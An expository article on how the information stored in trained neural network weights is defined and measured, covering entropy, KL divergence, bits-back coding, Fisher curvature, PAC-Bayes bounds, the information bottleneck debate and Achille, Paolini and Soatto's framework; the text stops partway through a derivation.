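# The information content of trained neural networks: what weights store and how it is measured

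## What does it mean to say that a trained network's weights contain information?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for example, combines pixel values through successive layers of weights and outputs a probability for each possible label. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps so that the network gives higher probability to the correct labels on a set of examples, the training set. After training, the network no longer uses the training set and only the weights remain, so any information the network retains from the data must be in them. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) starts from this fact.

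The amount of information in a trained network's weights matters because a network that had merely stored its training labels would be useless on new examples. Researchers have long hoped that this amount would predict how well a network generalises, that is, how well it performs on data it wasn't trained on. But they first have to define "amount", and the obvious definitions, such as file size, don't work.

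### Bits, nats, entropy and loss

Information theory measures the information in an outcome by how surprising it is. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin flip carries one bit and a one-in-eight draw carries three. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. *Entropy* is the average surprise over all outcomes, −Σ p log p. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, less than a fair coin's one bit because its flips are easier to predict.

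Entropy also limits compression, because no lossless code can use fewer bits on average. A code that gives shorter codewords to likelier outcomes can get within one bit of the entropy. Choosing a probability distribution is therefore equivalent to choosing a code, which is why researchers move freely between the two.

The *loss* measures how badly a network does on an example. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label. If that probability is one half, the loss is 0.69 nats; if it is 0.99, the loss is 0.01 nats. The loss is therefore also a code length, the amount of information needed to send the label to somebody who already has the input and the network.

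### Three measures that fail

A simple first measure is storage size, the number of weights times the bits per weight. A billion weights at 16 bits each take up two gigabytes. Some of that space is redundant. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used histograms of the stored values to calculate their entropy in language models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. For bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, they found only about 11 to 12 bits per weight. Most of the redundancy is in the exponent, the part of each number that sets its scale. According to *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), the exponent takes up eight bits of storage but has only two or three bits of entropy, because trained weights are concentrated in a narrow range of magnitudes.

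Even after compression, the size of the weights does not measure what a network has learned. The weight histogram of an untrained network filled with random numbers also has high entropy, though the network has learned nothing. Achille and colleagues argue that if rounding a weight, deleting it or replacing it with a random number leaves the loss unchanged, the weight holds no information about the task, however much storage it takes up.

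Under an old rule of thumb in statistics, a model should have fewer adjustable numbers than training examples. Neural networks have far more, yet they still generalise. Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, explain this by arguing that the number of weights is usually a poor measure of the information the network stores.

*Mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another, looks like a better candidate. If you roll a fair die and learn only whether the number is odd or even, six equally likely outcomes become three, so the number and its parity share one bit. We would like to measure the information shared by the training set and the weights in the same way.

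Mutual information measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. One finished set of weights and one training set are both fixed, so there is no uncertainty to reduce and their mutual information is zero. To get any other value, one has to imagine drawing many training sets from some distribution and training a network on each. If training is deterministic, so that the same data always give the same weights, the mutual information is the entire entropy of the weights over all those runs, including irrelevant digits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can even be infinite. Achille and colleagues note the same degeneracy between a network's input and its output, since the output is a fixed function of the input. Randomness in training can make the mutual information finite, but calculating it requires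 knowing the distribution of possible training sets and averaging over it, which nobody can do for a real network.

The third candidate does not use probability. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. The definition is hard to improve on, but it is useless for measurement. Finding a shorter program lowers the estimate, but proving that none exists would require determining, for every shorter program that is still running, whether it will ever stop and print the string, and no general procedure can do that. The length also depends on the programming language, which Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, names as the main limitation of the theory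 of learning built on Kolmogorov complexity.

The training script, together with its random seed and the whole training set, is a program that prints a trained network's weights exactly. Its length is therefore an upper limit on the complexity of the weights. But the program includes every training example in full, whether or not the network retained anything from it, so its length doesn't indicate what the network kept.

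Musat proves that, in idealised networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store weights at fixed precision, the smallest overall size of weights that can compute a function grows in step with the function's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes it) divided by the logarithm of that complexity. The size of a trained network's weights can be measured, but training is not guaranteed to find the smallest ones, so the result makes the complexity no easier to determine.

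### Sending weights with noise

Storage size and Kolmogorov complexity both require the exact weights, though nobody needs that much precision. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp worked out how many fewer bits are needed to describe the weights less precisely.

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp describe a sender who has the inputs and correct outputs for all the training cases, and a receiver who has only the inputs. To communicate the outputs, the sender trains a network whose design both have agreed on, transmits its weights, and then transmits a correction for each case where the network's output is wrong. The total is a *description length*, the number of bits needed to send a model together with the data it explains. Sending a model can make the whole message shorter. For example, 1,000 coin flips with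 900 heads take 1,000 bits if each flip is sent separately, but only about 479 bits if the sender first states the number of heads (10 bits) and then uses a code designed for a coin with that bias. Under the minimum description length principle, the modeller picks the model with the smallest total.

Suppose the two parties agree to code every weight with a bell curve centred on zero. The number of bits needed to send a weight then grows with the weight's square, and minimising the length of the message is the same as weight decay, the standard technique of penalising large weights during training. But this scheme writes every weight to the same fine precision, which Hinton and van Camp call "a terrible waste of bits".

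Their alternative is to send a noisy weight. The parties agree in advance on a distribution P for the weight. After training, the sender has a second distribution Q, centred on the trained value and as wide as the task will tolerate. What they show is that the cost of sending the weight is the *KL divergence* from P to Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right]$$

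The KL divergence of Q from P is the average number of extra bits needed to describe draws from Q with a code built for P. Recording fair coin flips with a code built for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time takes an average of 0.74 extra bits per flip. Swapping the two coins changes this to 0.53 bits, so the order of Q and P matters.

It isn't obvious that noise should make a weight cheaper, because any value that one transmits is still some definite number. The proof goes through an accounting trick, the "bits back" argument:

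1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one definite value w from Q, written to some very fine tolerance t.
2. The sender transmits w with the agreed code, at a cost of −log t − log P(w). For a fine tolerance this is a large number.
3. The sender transmits the corrections, and the receiver can now reconstruct all the right outputs.
4. The receiver, who now holds the full training set, runs the same training algorithm and arrives at the same Q. Knowing Q and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used in the first step.
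5. Those random bits, −log t − log Q(w) of them, have reached the receiver as well. They could have been any other message the sender wanted to get across, so they come off the bill.

This leaves log Q(w) − log P(w), whose average over Q is the KL divergence. The tolerance t has dropped out, so weights of unlimited precision no longer require an unlimited code length. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits Wallace with introducing this kind of coding in 1990.

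Suppose P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trained weight is 0.5. If the task requires the weight to have a standard deviation of at most 0.1, the weight contains 1.9 nats of information. At 0.01 it contains 4.2 nats, and each further tenfold gain in precision adds about 2.3. If the weight can be as noisy as P itself, it contains 0.125 nats. A weight that could be replaced with a fresh draw from P contains no information, even though it takes up as much storage as any other weight.

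Hinton and van Camp tested the KL penalty on a problem where overfitting is severe. They had 105 training cases, each a peptide molecule described by 128 numbers, and a network with 521 weights to predict how effective the molecule was. They measured error on 420 other molecules, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1.0. The network scored 0.967 with no penalty on its weights, barely better than guessing the average, 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay, and 0.286 with the KL penalty. They called the results preliminary. The solution with the shortest description was a network that ignored its inputs and always guessed roughly the average, which they called "a serious embarrassment" either for the minimum description length principle or for their way of describing weights. To avoid that solution, they had to start training with a twentieth of the penalty and raise it in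 steps.

The second catch, which matters more for modern networks, is that sending a network is worthwhile only if it takes fewer nats than sending the labels outright. The labels for 50,000 images in ten equally common classes take about 115,000 nats. Achille and colleagues observe that in typical deep networks, describing the millions of weights takes far more nats than describing the labels, and a description that long cannot rule out that the network has simply memorised them.

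### Curvature: the Hessian and the Fisher matrix

How much noise a weight tolerates depends on how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes. The *Hessian* H describes this curvature. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for each pair of weights. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so a small shift δw in the weights raises the loss by about ½ δwᵀHδw. With a single weight and H = 4, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.02.

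The *Fisher information matrix* F is a close relative. It describes how far a shift moves the network's output probabilities, regardless of whether they get better or worse. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the relation, averaged over inputs, as

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{w+\delta w}\,\|\,p_{w}\right)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta w^{\top}F\,\delta w+\text{terms of third order and higher}$$

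(Achille and colleagues print it without the ½, which is worth knowing when one compares formulas.) The matrix itself is

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\nabla\log p_w(y|x)\,\nabla\log p_w(y|x)^{\top}\right]$$

To estimate the Fisher information, one feeds the network an input x, draws a label y from its predicted probabilities, computes the derivative of that label's log-probability with respect to each weight, and averages the products of pairs of these derivatives over many draws. A classifier with one weight w that answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1+e⁻ʷ) has Fisher information p(1−p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Shifting w by 0.1 changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about 0.00125 nats in the first case and about a twenty-fifth of that in the second.

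The labels in this recipe are sampled from the network's own predictions, so the true labels affect the result only through the trained weights. Many programmers use the training labels instead as a shortcut, which gives the "empirical Fisher". Martens warns against this with an example in which a model with a single weight θ predicts a bell curve with mean θ and variance 1, and the only training value is 0. The Fisher information is 1 for every θ, but the empirical Fisher is θ², which is 0 at θ = 0, where training ends. Relying on it would wrongly suggest that any amount of noise could be added to the weight without harm.

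The Fisher matrix is popular because it is easier to handle than the Hessian. It never has negative curvature, whereas the Hessian can away from a minimum. For the usual classification loss, Martens splits the Hessian into the Fisher matrix plus a remainder that weights each training example in proportion to the network's error on it. Achille and colleagues conclude that the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are nearly equal once the network predicts almost all training examples correctly.

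Near-perfect predictions make both matrices small, but that alone doesn't make them similar in proportion. Suppose a two-class network gives the right label a probability of 1−ε. The example's weight is ε in the remainder and ε(1−ε) in the Fisher matrix, so both weights shrink at nearly the same rate as ε approaches zero. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives a safer condition, which is that the matrices converge as the network's output distribution approaches the true one. Errors in opposite directions then cancel at each input, so the remainder averages out.

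Curvature affects coding length through the amount of noise a weight can tolerate. Noise of variance σ² on a weight with Fisher entry f changes the outputs by about ½fσ² nats. If one weight has a hundredth of the Fisher information of another, it can tolerate noise with ten times the standard deviation for the same change in the outputs. By Hinton and van Camp's formula, it then takes about 2.3 fewer nats to send.

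### From coding length to test error

None of this yet bears on examples that the network has not seen. The bridge is a family of theorems known as PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Achille and colleagues take theirs from McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*:

$$L_{\text{test}}(Q)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\beta}}\left[L_{\text{train}}(Q)+\frac{\beta}{N}\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right]$$

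N is the number of training examples, which must be independent draws from one distribution. L_train(Q) is the average loss per training example for networks with weights drawn from Q, and L_test(Q) is the expected loss of the same networks on a new example. P and the constant β must not depend on the training data, and β must exceed ½. The inequality then holds with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the training set.

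The training loss in the bound has to be the average over examples, although Achille and colleagues define it elsewhere as a sum. The loss on each example must also lie between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one has to cap it, as McAllester suggests, or count errors instead.

With 50,000 training examples, a training loss of 0.02, β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front is 2 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, which is negligible here. If the KL divergence is 5,000 nats, the bound is 2 × (0.02 + 5,004.6/50,000), or about 0.24. This is well above the training loss but still a meaningful guarantee. At 50,000 nats, the bound is about 2.04, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 near 24,000 nats, a little under half a nat per training example.

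The same formula can take storage size into account. McAllester works out the case where P treats all settings of d weights at b bits each as equally likely, and the KL term becomes bd ln 2. For a million 16-bit weights, that term is 11 million nats, and the bound in the example above comes to about 444. The bound falls below 1 only if the network has no more than about 2,160 such weights. So if a bound of this kind is ever to cover a large network, the reduction in the KL term has to come from weights that need little precision.

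A small KL divergence guarantees a small gap between training and test loss, but when the divergence is large, the gap can be small or large. Many networks whose bounds are too loose to be useful do very well on new data.

### Three questions under one name

Yang and colleagues ask whether the notions of compression in this field are aspects of one property or separate properties that share a name. For information in the weights, it is safest to assume they are separate and to keep three questions apart.

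In one sense, the information in a network's weights is what someone could learn about the training set by inspecting them. Mutual information measures this, and it matters for privacy. The amount depends on the training procedure and on which other training sets were possible.

Another question is how precisely one must specify the weights to get the learned function. Hinton and van Camp measure this with a KL term, and Bernstein and Yue use a measure based on how rarely a random network fits the data.

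Capacity is the most information the weights could hold. Numerical precision sets an upper limit, since a 16-bit weight cannot hold more than 16 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) rightly calls this limit trivial. Measured capacities are far lower, at around 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style language models.

The quantities constrain one another. Yang and colleagues show that, for weights of finite precision, the mutual information between the training inputs and the part of the network that encodes them cannot exceed the entropy of the weights, which in turn cannot exceed the average length of any code that reproduces the weights exactly. The gaps between these quantities can be huge. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on a million photographs whose label depends only on whether one particular pixel is bright, and then copies one of the photographs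 into weights that have no effect on the output. Anyone who knows where to look can recover the whole photograph from the weights. The learned function still takes only a few nats to specify, because the idle weights add nothing to the length of the description, and training has not changed the network's capacity.

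## How did the information bottleneck move from a network's activations to its weights?

The information bottleneck began as a method for compressing signals. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, considered how to shorten a signal when only part of it matters. A transcript is far smaller than a recording of the same speech and loses nothing if the words are all one needs, but it is of little use for identifying the speaker. What counts as relevant therefore depends on a second variable, the target. They call the signal X, the target Y and the compressed signal X̃, and look for the compression rule that minimises

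$$I(\tilde X;X)-\beta\,I(\tilde X;Y)$$

Here I(X̃;X) is the mutual information between the compressed signal and the original, which measures how much of the signal is kept, and I(X̃;Y) is the information the compressed signal carries about the target. β is the number of bits of the signal one would store to gain one bit about the target. At β = 0 the best rule maps every signal to the same codeword, and as β grows the rule keeps more detail.

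Suppose X is a card from a full pack of 52 and Y is its colour. Keeping the exact card takes 5.7 bits, the suit 2 bits and the colour alone 1 bit. All three give the full bit of information about Y, so keeping only the colour is always the best of them. It is better than keeping nothing when β exceeds 1.

For the general case, Tishby and colleagues derive the form of the best rule:

$$p(\tilde x|x)=\frac{p(\tilde x)}{Z(x,\beta)}\exp\left[-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|\tilde x)\right)\right]$$

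Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. The chance that input x goes to codeword x̃ falls as the KL divergence between their predictions about Y grows. Inputs that predict the same target share codewords, however different they look. Calculating the rule requires knowing the joint distribution of X and Y.

### Layers as bottlenecks

A network's *activations* are the values its units take when it processes one input. Tishby and Zaslavsky's *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) treated the activations of each hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) as a compressed version of the input. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so later layers cannot recover information that an earlier one has lost. Two numbers then describe a layer T: its information about the input, I(X;T), and about the label, I(T;Y). A plot of one against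 the other is called the information plane.

Tishby and Zaslavsky also claimed that compression is necessary for generalisation. They relied on an earlier bound on how far the information about the label, as estimated from n examples, can exceed its true value. The gap is at most of the order of K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of classes and K ≈ 2^I(X̃;X) is the effective number of codewords. Each extra bit that a layer keeps doubles K, so the same guarantee requires four times as many examples. This doesn't quite show that compression is necessary, because the bound covers the worst case and a layer with a poor guarantee may still generalise well.

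In 2015 this was theory, and its authors saw no reason to believe that ordinary training would reach the optimal trade-off. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that it did. Their task had 4,096 possible inputs, each a string of 12 binary digits with a yes-or-no label. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2, and each hidden unit applied the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. They repeated the experiment from 50 random starting points.

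For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand, called the compression phase, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. Once the error is small, the slope estimates differ between batches by more than the size of the average slope, and the weights drift at random among settings that fit the data. They argued that this drift removes irrelevant detail, and that this is largely why deep networks don't overfit. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, however, compression also removed information about the label.

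### The dispute over the compression phase

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the function max(0, x), which is often the default in practice, the compression phase disappeared. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU.

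They explain the difference with a single hidden unit that multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh. While the weight is small, increasing it spreads the activations over more bins, and the measured information rises. Once the weight is large, nearly all activations fall into two bins, near −1 and 1, and carry about one bit. Training a tanh network usually makes its weights large enough to cause this drop. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading out as the weight grows.

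The activations of an ordinary network are a fixed function of a continuous input, so their mutual information with that input is generally infinite. Measured values are finite because researchers sort the activations into bins, which are not part of the network. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute exactly the same function, and so generalise equally well, but differ in measured information.

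They also tested the rest of the theory. Tanh networks compressed about as much when each training step used all the examples, which removes the randomness from gradient descent. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting, and a linear network generalised well without compressing. One experiment, in which only 30 of 100 inputs mattered to the task, supported the intuition that a network must ignore irrelevant input. Information about the other 70 eventually fell, but it did so while the network was still fitting the data, and total information about the input showed no compression.

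Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided infinite mutual information by studying networks with noise in their activations. In these networks, the activations lose information about the input when training pulls examples of the same class into tight clusters. They showed that binning also measures this clustering, so the original experiments had tracked a real effect, though not the mutual information of the networks they studied. They also offered new evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

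The theory's authors rejected the criticism. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes their public reply that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". That reply doesn't answer the main objection, because Saxe and colleagues had also found no compression in linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly for a given level of noise. But they drew too sharp a contrast between tanh and ReLU. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks compress in some runs and not in others, and that networks with three other non-saturating activation functions compress on average over 50 runs.

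In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to language models. They ran 10,000 text samples through OLMo2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, at successive points in its training. They found both phases, with information about the text to be predicted rising first and information about the input falling later. Smaller models had difficulty compressing late in training. Across six families of models, those closer to the optimal trade-off scored higher on six benchmarks.

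These are the largest measurements so far, but they don't settle the dispute. The estimator scales every activation vector to length one, softly assigns it to a set of random directions and calculates the entropy of the assignments. This is a smoother form of binning, so the values still depend on how coarsely the analyst divides the space. Most of the results also count only a single token (a word or part of one) as the input, although the activations depend on all the preceding text. A correlation across models also cannot show that compression causes good performance. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees convergence to an optimal bottleneck, and cites evidence that even the late layers of language models hold very rich information. Transformers, the usual design for these models, add each layer's input to its output, which tends to inhibit compression. As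 of 2026, the two phases seem real in some networks under a coarse measure, but the claim that they explain generalisation remains unproven.

### From the next input to the training set

Even a perfect estimator of activation information would be a poor measure of what a network has learned from its training data. If a network gives each of 50,000 different training images a different pattern of activations, the pattern identifies the image. The mutual information between them is then ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, whether the network is trained or random. The pattern also determines the training label, since each image has only one.

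If a network has memorised its training labels and its last layer holds only the label, that layer is an ideal bottleneck on the training set, because it keeps everything relevant to the label and discards the rest. This is true even if the labels were random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged a similar difficulty, that mutual information does not distinguish a simple deterministic rule from an essentially random one, and proposed adding noise to get around it.

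Saxe and colleagues mention a possible way out, which is to treat the weights as the random variable. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, had done this. They put the training set D in the place of the signal and the weights w in the place of the compressed signal. An activation bottleneck limits what a network keeps of the input it is processing, whereas their bottleneck limits what it keeps of the data it has already seen. (They also prove that, under certain assumptions, reducing the second reduces the first.)

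To give w and D a meaningful mutual information, Achille and Soatto treat the parameters θ of the unknown data distribution as random, draw D from that distribution, and let training return a distribution q(w|D) over weights instead of a single setting. If x stands for all the training inputs and y for all their labels, the cross-entropy loss, summed over the training set, splits into four terms:

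$$H_{p,q}(y|x,w)=H(y|x,\theta)+I(\theta;y|x,w)+\mathbb{E}_{x,w}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|x,w)\,\|\,q(y|x,w)\right)-I(y;w|x,\theta)$$

- H(y|x,θ) is the error that would remain even if one knew the data distribution, for instance because some images are ambiguous.
- I(θ;y|x,w) is what the labels reveal about the data distribution that the weights have failed to capture.
- The KL term is the gap between the network's predictions, q, and the best predictions anyone could make from its weights, p.
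- I(y;w|x,θ) is what the weights hold about these particular labels beyond anything the data distribution explains. This is memorisation.

The memorisation term is the only one with a minus sign, so with the other terms fixed, each nat of memorised label information lowers the training loss by one nat. Minimising the loss therefore favours memorisation.

The natural remedy is to add I(y;w|x,θ) back to the loss, but Achille and Soatto judge that calculating it is at least as hard as fitting the model. They penalise all the information that the weights hold about the training set instead, which is never less than the memorised part:

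$$\mathcal{L}=H_{p,q}(y|x,w)+\beta\,I(w;D)$$

This β multiplies the information kept, so a larger value means more compression, the opposite of its effect in the 1999 formula. The penalty also applies to useful information about the data distribution. But that information cannot exceed the entropy of θ, while memorised information grows in proportion to the number of examples.

I(w;D) cannot be calculated for a real network either, so Achille and Soatto replace it with the KL divergence between q(w|D) and a fixed distribution p(w). Hinton and van Camp used the same quantity to count the bits needed to send noisy weights. Averaged over training sets, this KL divergence is at least I(w;D), and it equals I(w;D) if p(w) is the average of q(w|D) over training sets.

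In practice, the method multiplies each weight by random noise and makes the variance of the noise's logarithm, αᵢ, adjustable. For p(w) it uses a log-uniform distribution, which treats all orders of magnitude alike. The penalty then becomes −½ Σ ln αᵢ plus a constant, so raising one αᵢ a hundredfold lowers the penalty by 2.3 nats. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and the noise together, and leaves the most noise where it raises the loss least. An experimenter can therefore make the network store more or less information by changing β. In the information-plane experiments, by contrast, changing the bins altered only the measurement, because the bins existed only in the analysis.

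A log-uniform distribution over all magnitudes cannot integrate to one, so the measured information includes an arbitrary constant. Only differences in information are meaningful, and the corresponding PAC-Bayes bound gives no guarantee on test error. Achille, Paolini and Soatto later left the choice of code open.

### Random labels and true labels

For random labels, the theory predicts that the network should memorise every label when β, the penalty per nat of information in the weights, is below 1, and none when β is above 1, regardless of the number of examples. With ten equally likely classes, guessing gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per label. Memorising a label removes that loss but stores 2.3 nats in the weights, which adds a penalty of 2.3β. For 10,000 labels, guessing gives a total loss of about 23,000 nats, while memorising them all gives a total penalty of about 11,500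 at β = 0.5 and 46,000 at β = 2.

True labels follow a pattern, and one pattern covers many examples. Guessing 50,000 labels gives a total cross-entropy of 115,000 nats. If 5,000 nats in the weights were enough to predict those labels, storing the pattern would lower the total loss until β reached 23. With β between 1 and 23, learning the pattern would lower the total loss, while memorising individual labels would raise it.

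Achille and Soatto tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that standard networks can fit random labels on these images perfectly. Achille and Soatto trained a small version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, varying β and the number of training images. They used large batches of 500 images to reduce the noise from gradient descent, and they did not use weight decay or other regularisation.

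With random labels, the network went abruptly from fitting the training set to underfitting it as β increased past a value near 1, for training sets of various sizes. Three architectures were then trained on 10,000 random labels, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100. All three switched somewhat before β = 1, though a residual network came close to it. An early switch is expected because the KL term is at least as large as the true mutual information, so memorising stops reducing the total loss at a smaller β.

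With true labels, the network fitted the data without overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. The information it needed levelled off at a value that depended on the dataset and only weakly on the number of images. In another network trained on true labels, the test error levelled off as the number of weights grew. Varying β gave the U-shaped curve familiar from statistics, in which models underfit if they store too little information and overfit if they store too much.

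To measure memorisation directly, they fixed β at 0.1, low enough for the network to fit any labels, and randomised a growing share of the labels on 30,000 images. The more labels they randomised, the more information the trained weights held. With completely random labels, the weights held about 3 nats more per image than with true labels, somewhat more than the 2.3 nats in a label.

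## How do Achille, Paolini and Soatto define and calculate the information in the weights?

Achille and Soatto had measured information with one fixed code, the log-uniform distribution, which left an arbitrary constant in every value. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille and colleagues leave the choice of code to whoever does the measuring. That person picks a distribution P over weights before seeing the training set D, and another distribution Q after training. P is called the pre-distribution and Q the post-distribution, and Definition 2.1 of the paper combines them in a single cost:

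$$C_\beta(D;P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[L_D(w)\right]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

L_D(w) is the training loss, so the first term is the average loss of networks whose weights are drawn from Q. The KL term is the number of nats needed to send such noisy weights by Hinton and van Camp's method. The *Information in the Weights* at level β is KL(Q\*‖P), where Q\* is the choice of Q that minimizes the whole expression for a given P and β.

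A narrower Q gives a lower loss but takes more nats to send. β sets the trade-off, so at the best Q, one more nat of precision would lower the loss by at most β.

The paper writes the loss as a sum over training examples in one place and as an average in others, which changes the scale of β. With 50,000 examples, β = 1 on the sum gives the same best Q as β = 0.00002 on the average. When β = 1 on the summed loss, C is the length of Hinton and van Camp's whole message, including both the weights and the corrections.

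### A curve instead of a number

For typical deep networks that message is longer than the labels, so Achille and colleagues attach little importance to its length at any single β and instead study how the KL term changes as β varies. Each β gives one point on a curve of the lowest training loss obtainable with each amount of information.

*The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) relates this curve to Kolmogorov's structure function, which gives the lowest loss of any model whose shortest program has at most a certain length. One example is a classifier that tells aeroplanes from fireplaces by counting blue pixels. It needs very little information but isn't very precise. A classifier with a low error needs information about what an aeroplane looks like, so that it can tell one from a blue fireplace. Once a model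 has captured everything the examples share, it can lower the loss further only by memorising the remaining details, at one nat of information per nat of loss.

They also measured approximate curves of loss against information. They trained AllCNN, a convolutional image classifier, on four real datasets and on three sets of 20,000 to 40,000 images with random labels, then trained each network for another five epochs on the cost C at different values of β. As the information grew, the loss fell quickly on simple datasets and almost in a straight line on random labels. Every dataset had a value of β at which the network switched sharply from fitting the labels to ignoring them. This value was much lower for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, than for the handwritten digits of MNIST. It was about the same for all three random-label sets despite their different sizes.

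The random labels did not switch at β = 1, although they would have with an ideal code. Achille and colleagues attribute this to their choice of a very wide P. So the shape of the curve seems to reflect the data, but its position along the β axis also depends on the code.

### A code, not a belief

Most statisticians would call P a prior and Q a posterior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses how plausible each setting of the weights is before one sees the data, and Bayes' rule then determines the posterior. With the summed loss and β = 1, C is the negative of the "evidence lower bound" that people maximise to train Bayesian neural networks.

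Achille and colleagues deliberately avoid Bayesian terms because the weights have definite values once training has ended, so a true posterior over them would be a single point. Q describes noise that one could add to the weights after training, not how they fluctuate during training or differ between runs. Using a Gaussian Q therefore does not imply that trained weights follow a bell curve.

This makes the framework hard to refute, since a badly chosen P makes the message longer but isn't false. The only rule is that P must not depend on the training set. Otherwise, one could set P equal to Q after training, and every network would contain zero nats of information.

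### The best code for many training sets

Suppose training sets come from some known distribution, and training on D gives weights distributed as Q(w|D). One might then choose the P that makes the KL term as small as possible on average. Let Q̄ be the average of Q(w|D) over all training sets. The average cost of any code P splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathrm{KL}\left(Q(w|D)\,\|\,P\right)=\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathrm{KL}\left(Q(w|D)\,\|\,\bar Q\right)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\,\|\,P)$$

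P appears only in the last term, which cannot be negative and is zero only when P = Q̄, so the best code is Q̄. The remainder is the average divergence of Q(w|D) from its mean, which is by definition the mutual information I(w;D). Every other code is longer on average by KL(Q̄‖P).

The saving can be large, although nobody knows Q̄ for real networks. Suppose there are two possible training sets, equally likely, and training leaves a certain weight near 0.5 for one and near −0.5 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. Q̄ then has two narrow peaks, and sending the weight takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the receiver only needs to learn which peak it is in. The same noisy weight takes 4.23 nats if the code is a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation 1.

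Achille and colleagues show in their companion paper that Kolmogorov complexity is another special case. Let P give each setting w of the weights a probability proportional to e^(−K(w)), where K(w) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and let Q put all its probability on the trained weights. The KL divergence is then K(w) for the trained weights, up to a constant. K(w) cannot be calculated either.

### Bell curves and curvature

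The practical choice is Gaussian. Let P be a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation λ for every weight, and let Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w\*, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes the noise. For a network with k weights, the KL divergence between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac12\left[\frac{\|w^*\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{\lambda^2}+k\ln\lambda^2-\ln|\Sigma|-k\right]$$

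Here tr Σ is the sum of the noise variances and |Σ| is the determinant, which measures the volume of the noise cloud. At a minimum of the loss, with Hessian H, small noise raises the expected loss by ½ tr(HΣ). The part of the cost that depends on Σ is therefore

$$\frac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)+\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{\lambda^2}-\ln|\Sigma|\right]$$

Setting its derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives ½H + (β/2)(I/λ² − Σ⁻¹) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. Solving for the noise gives

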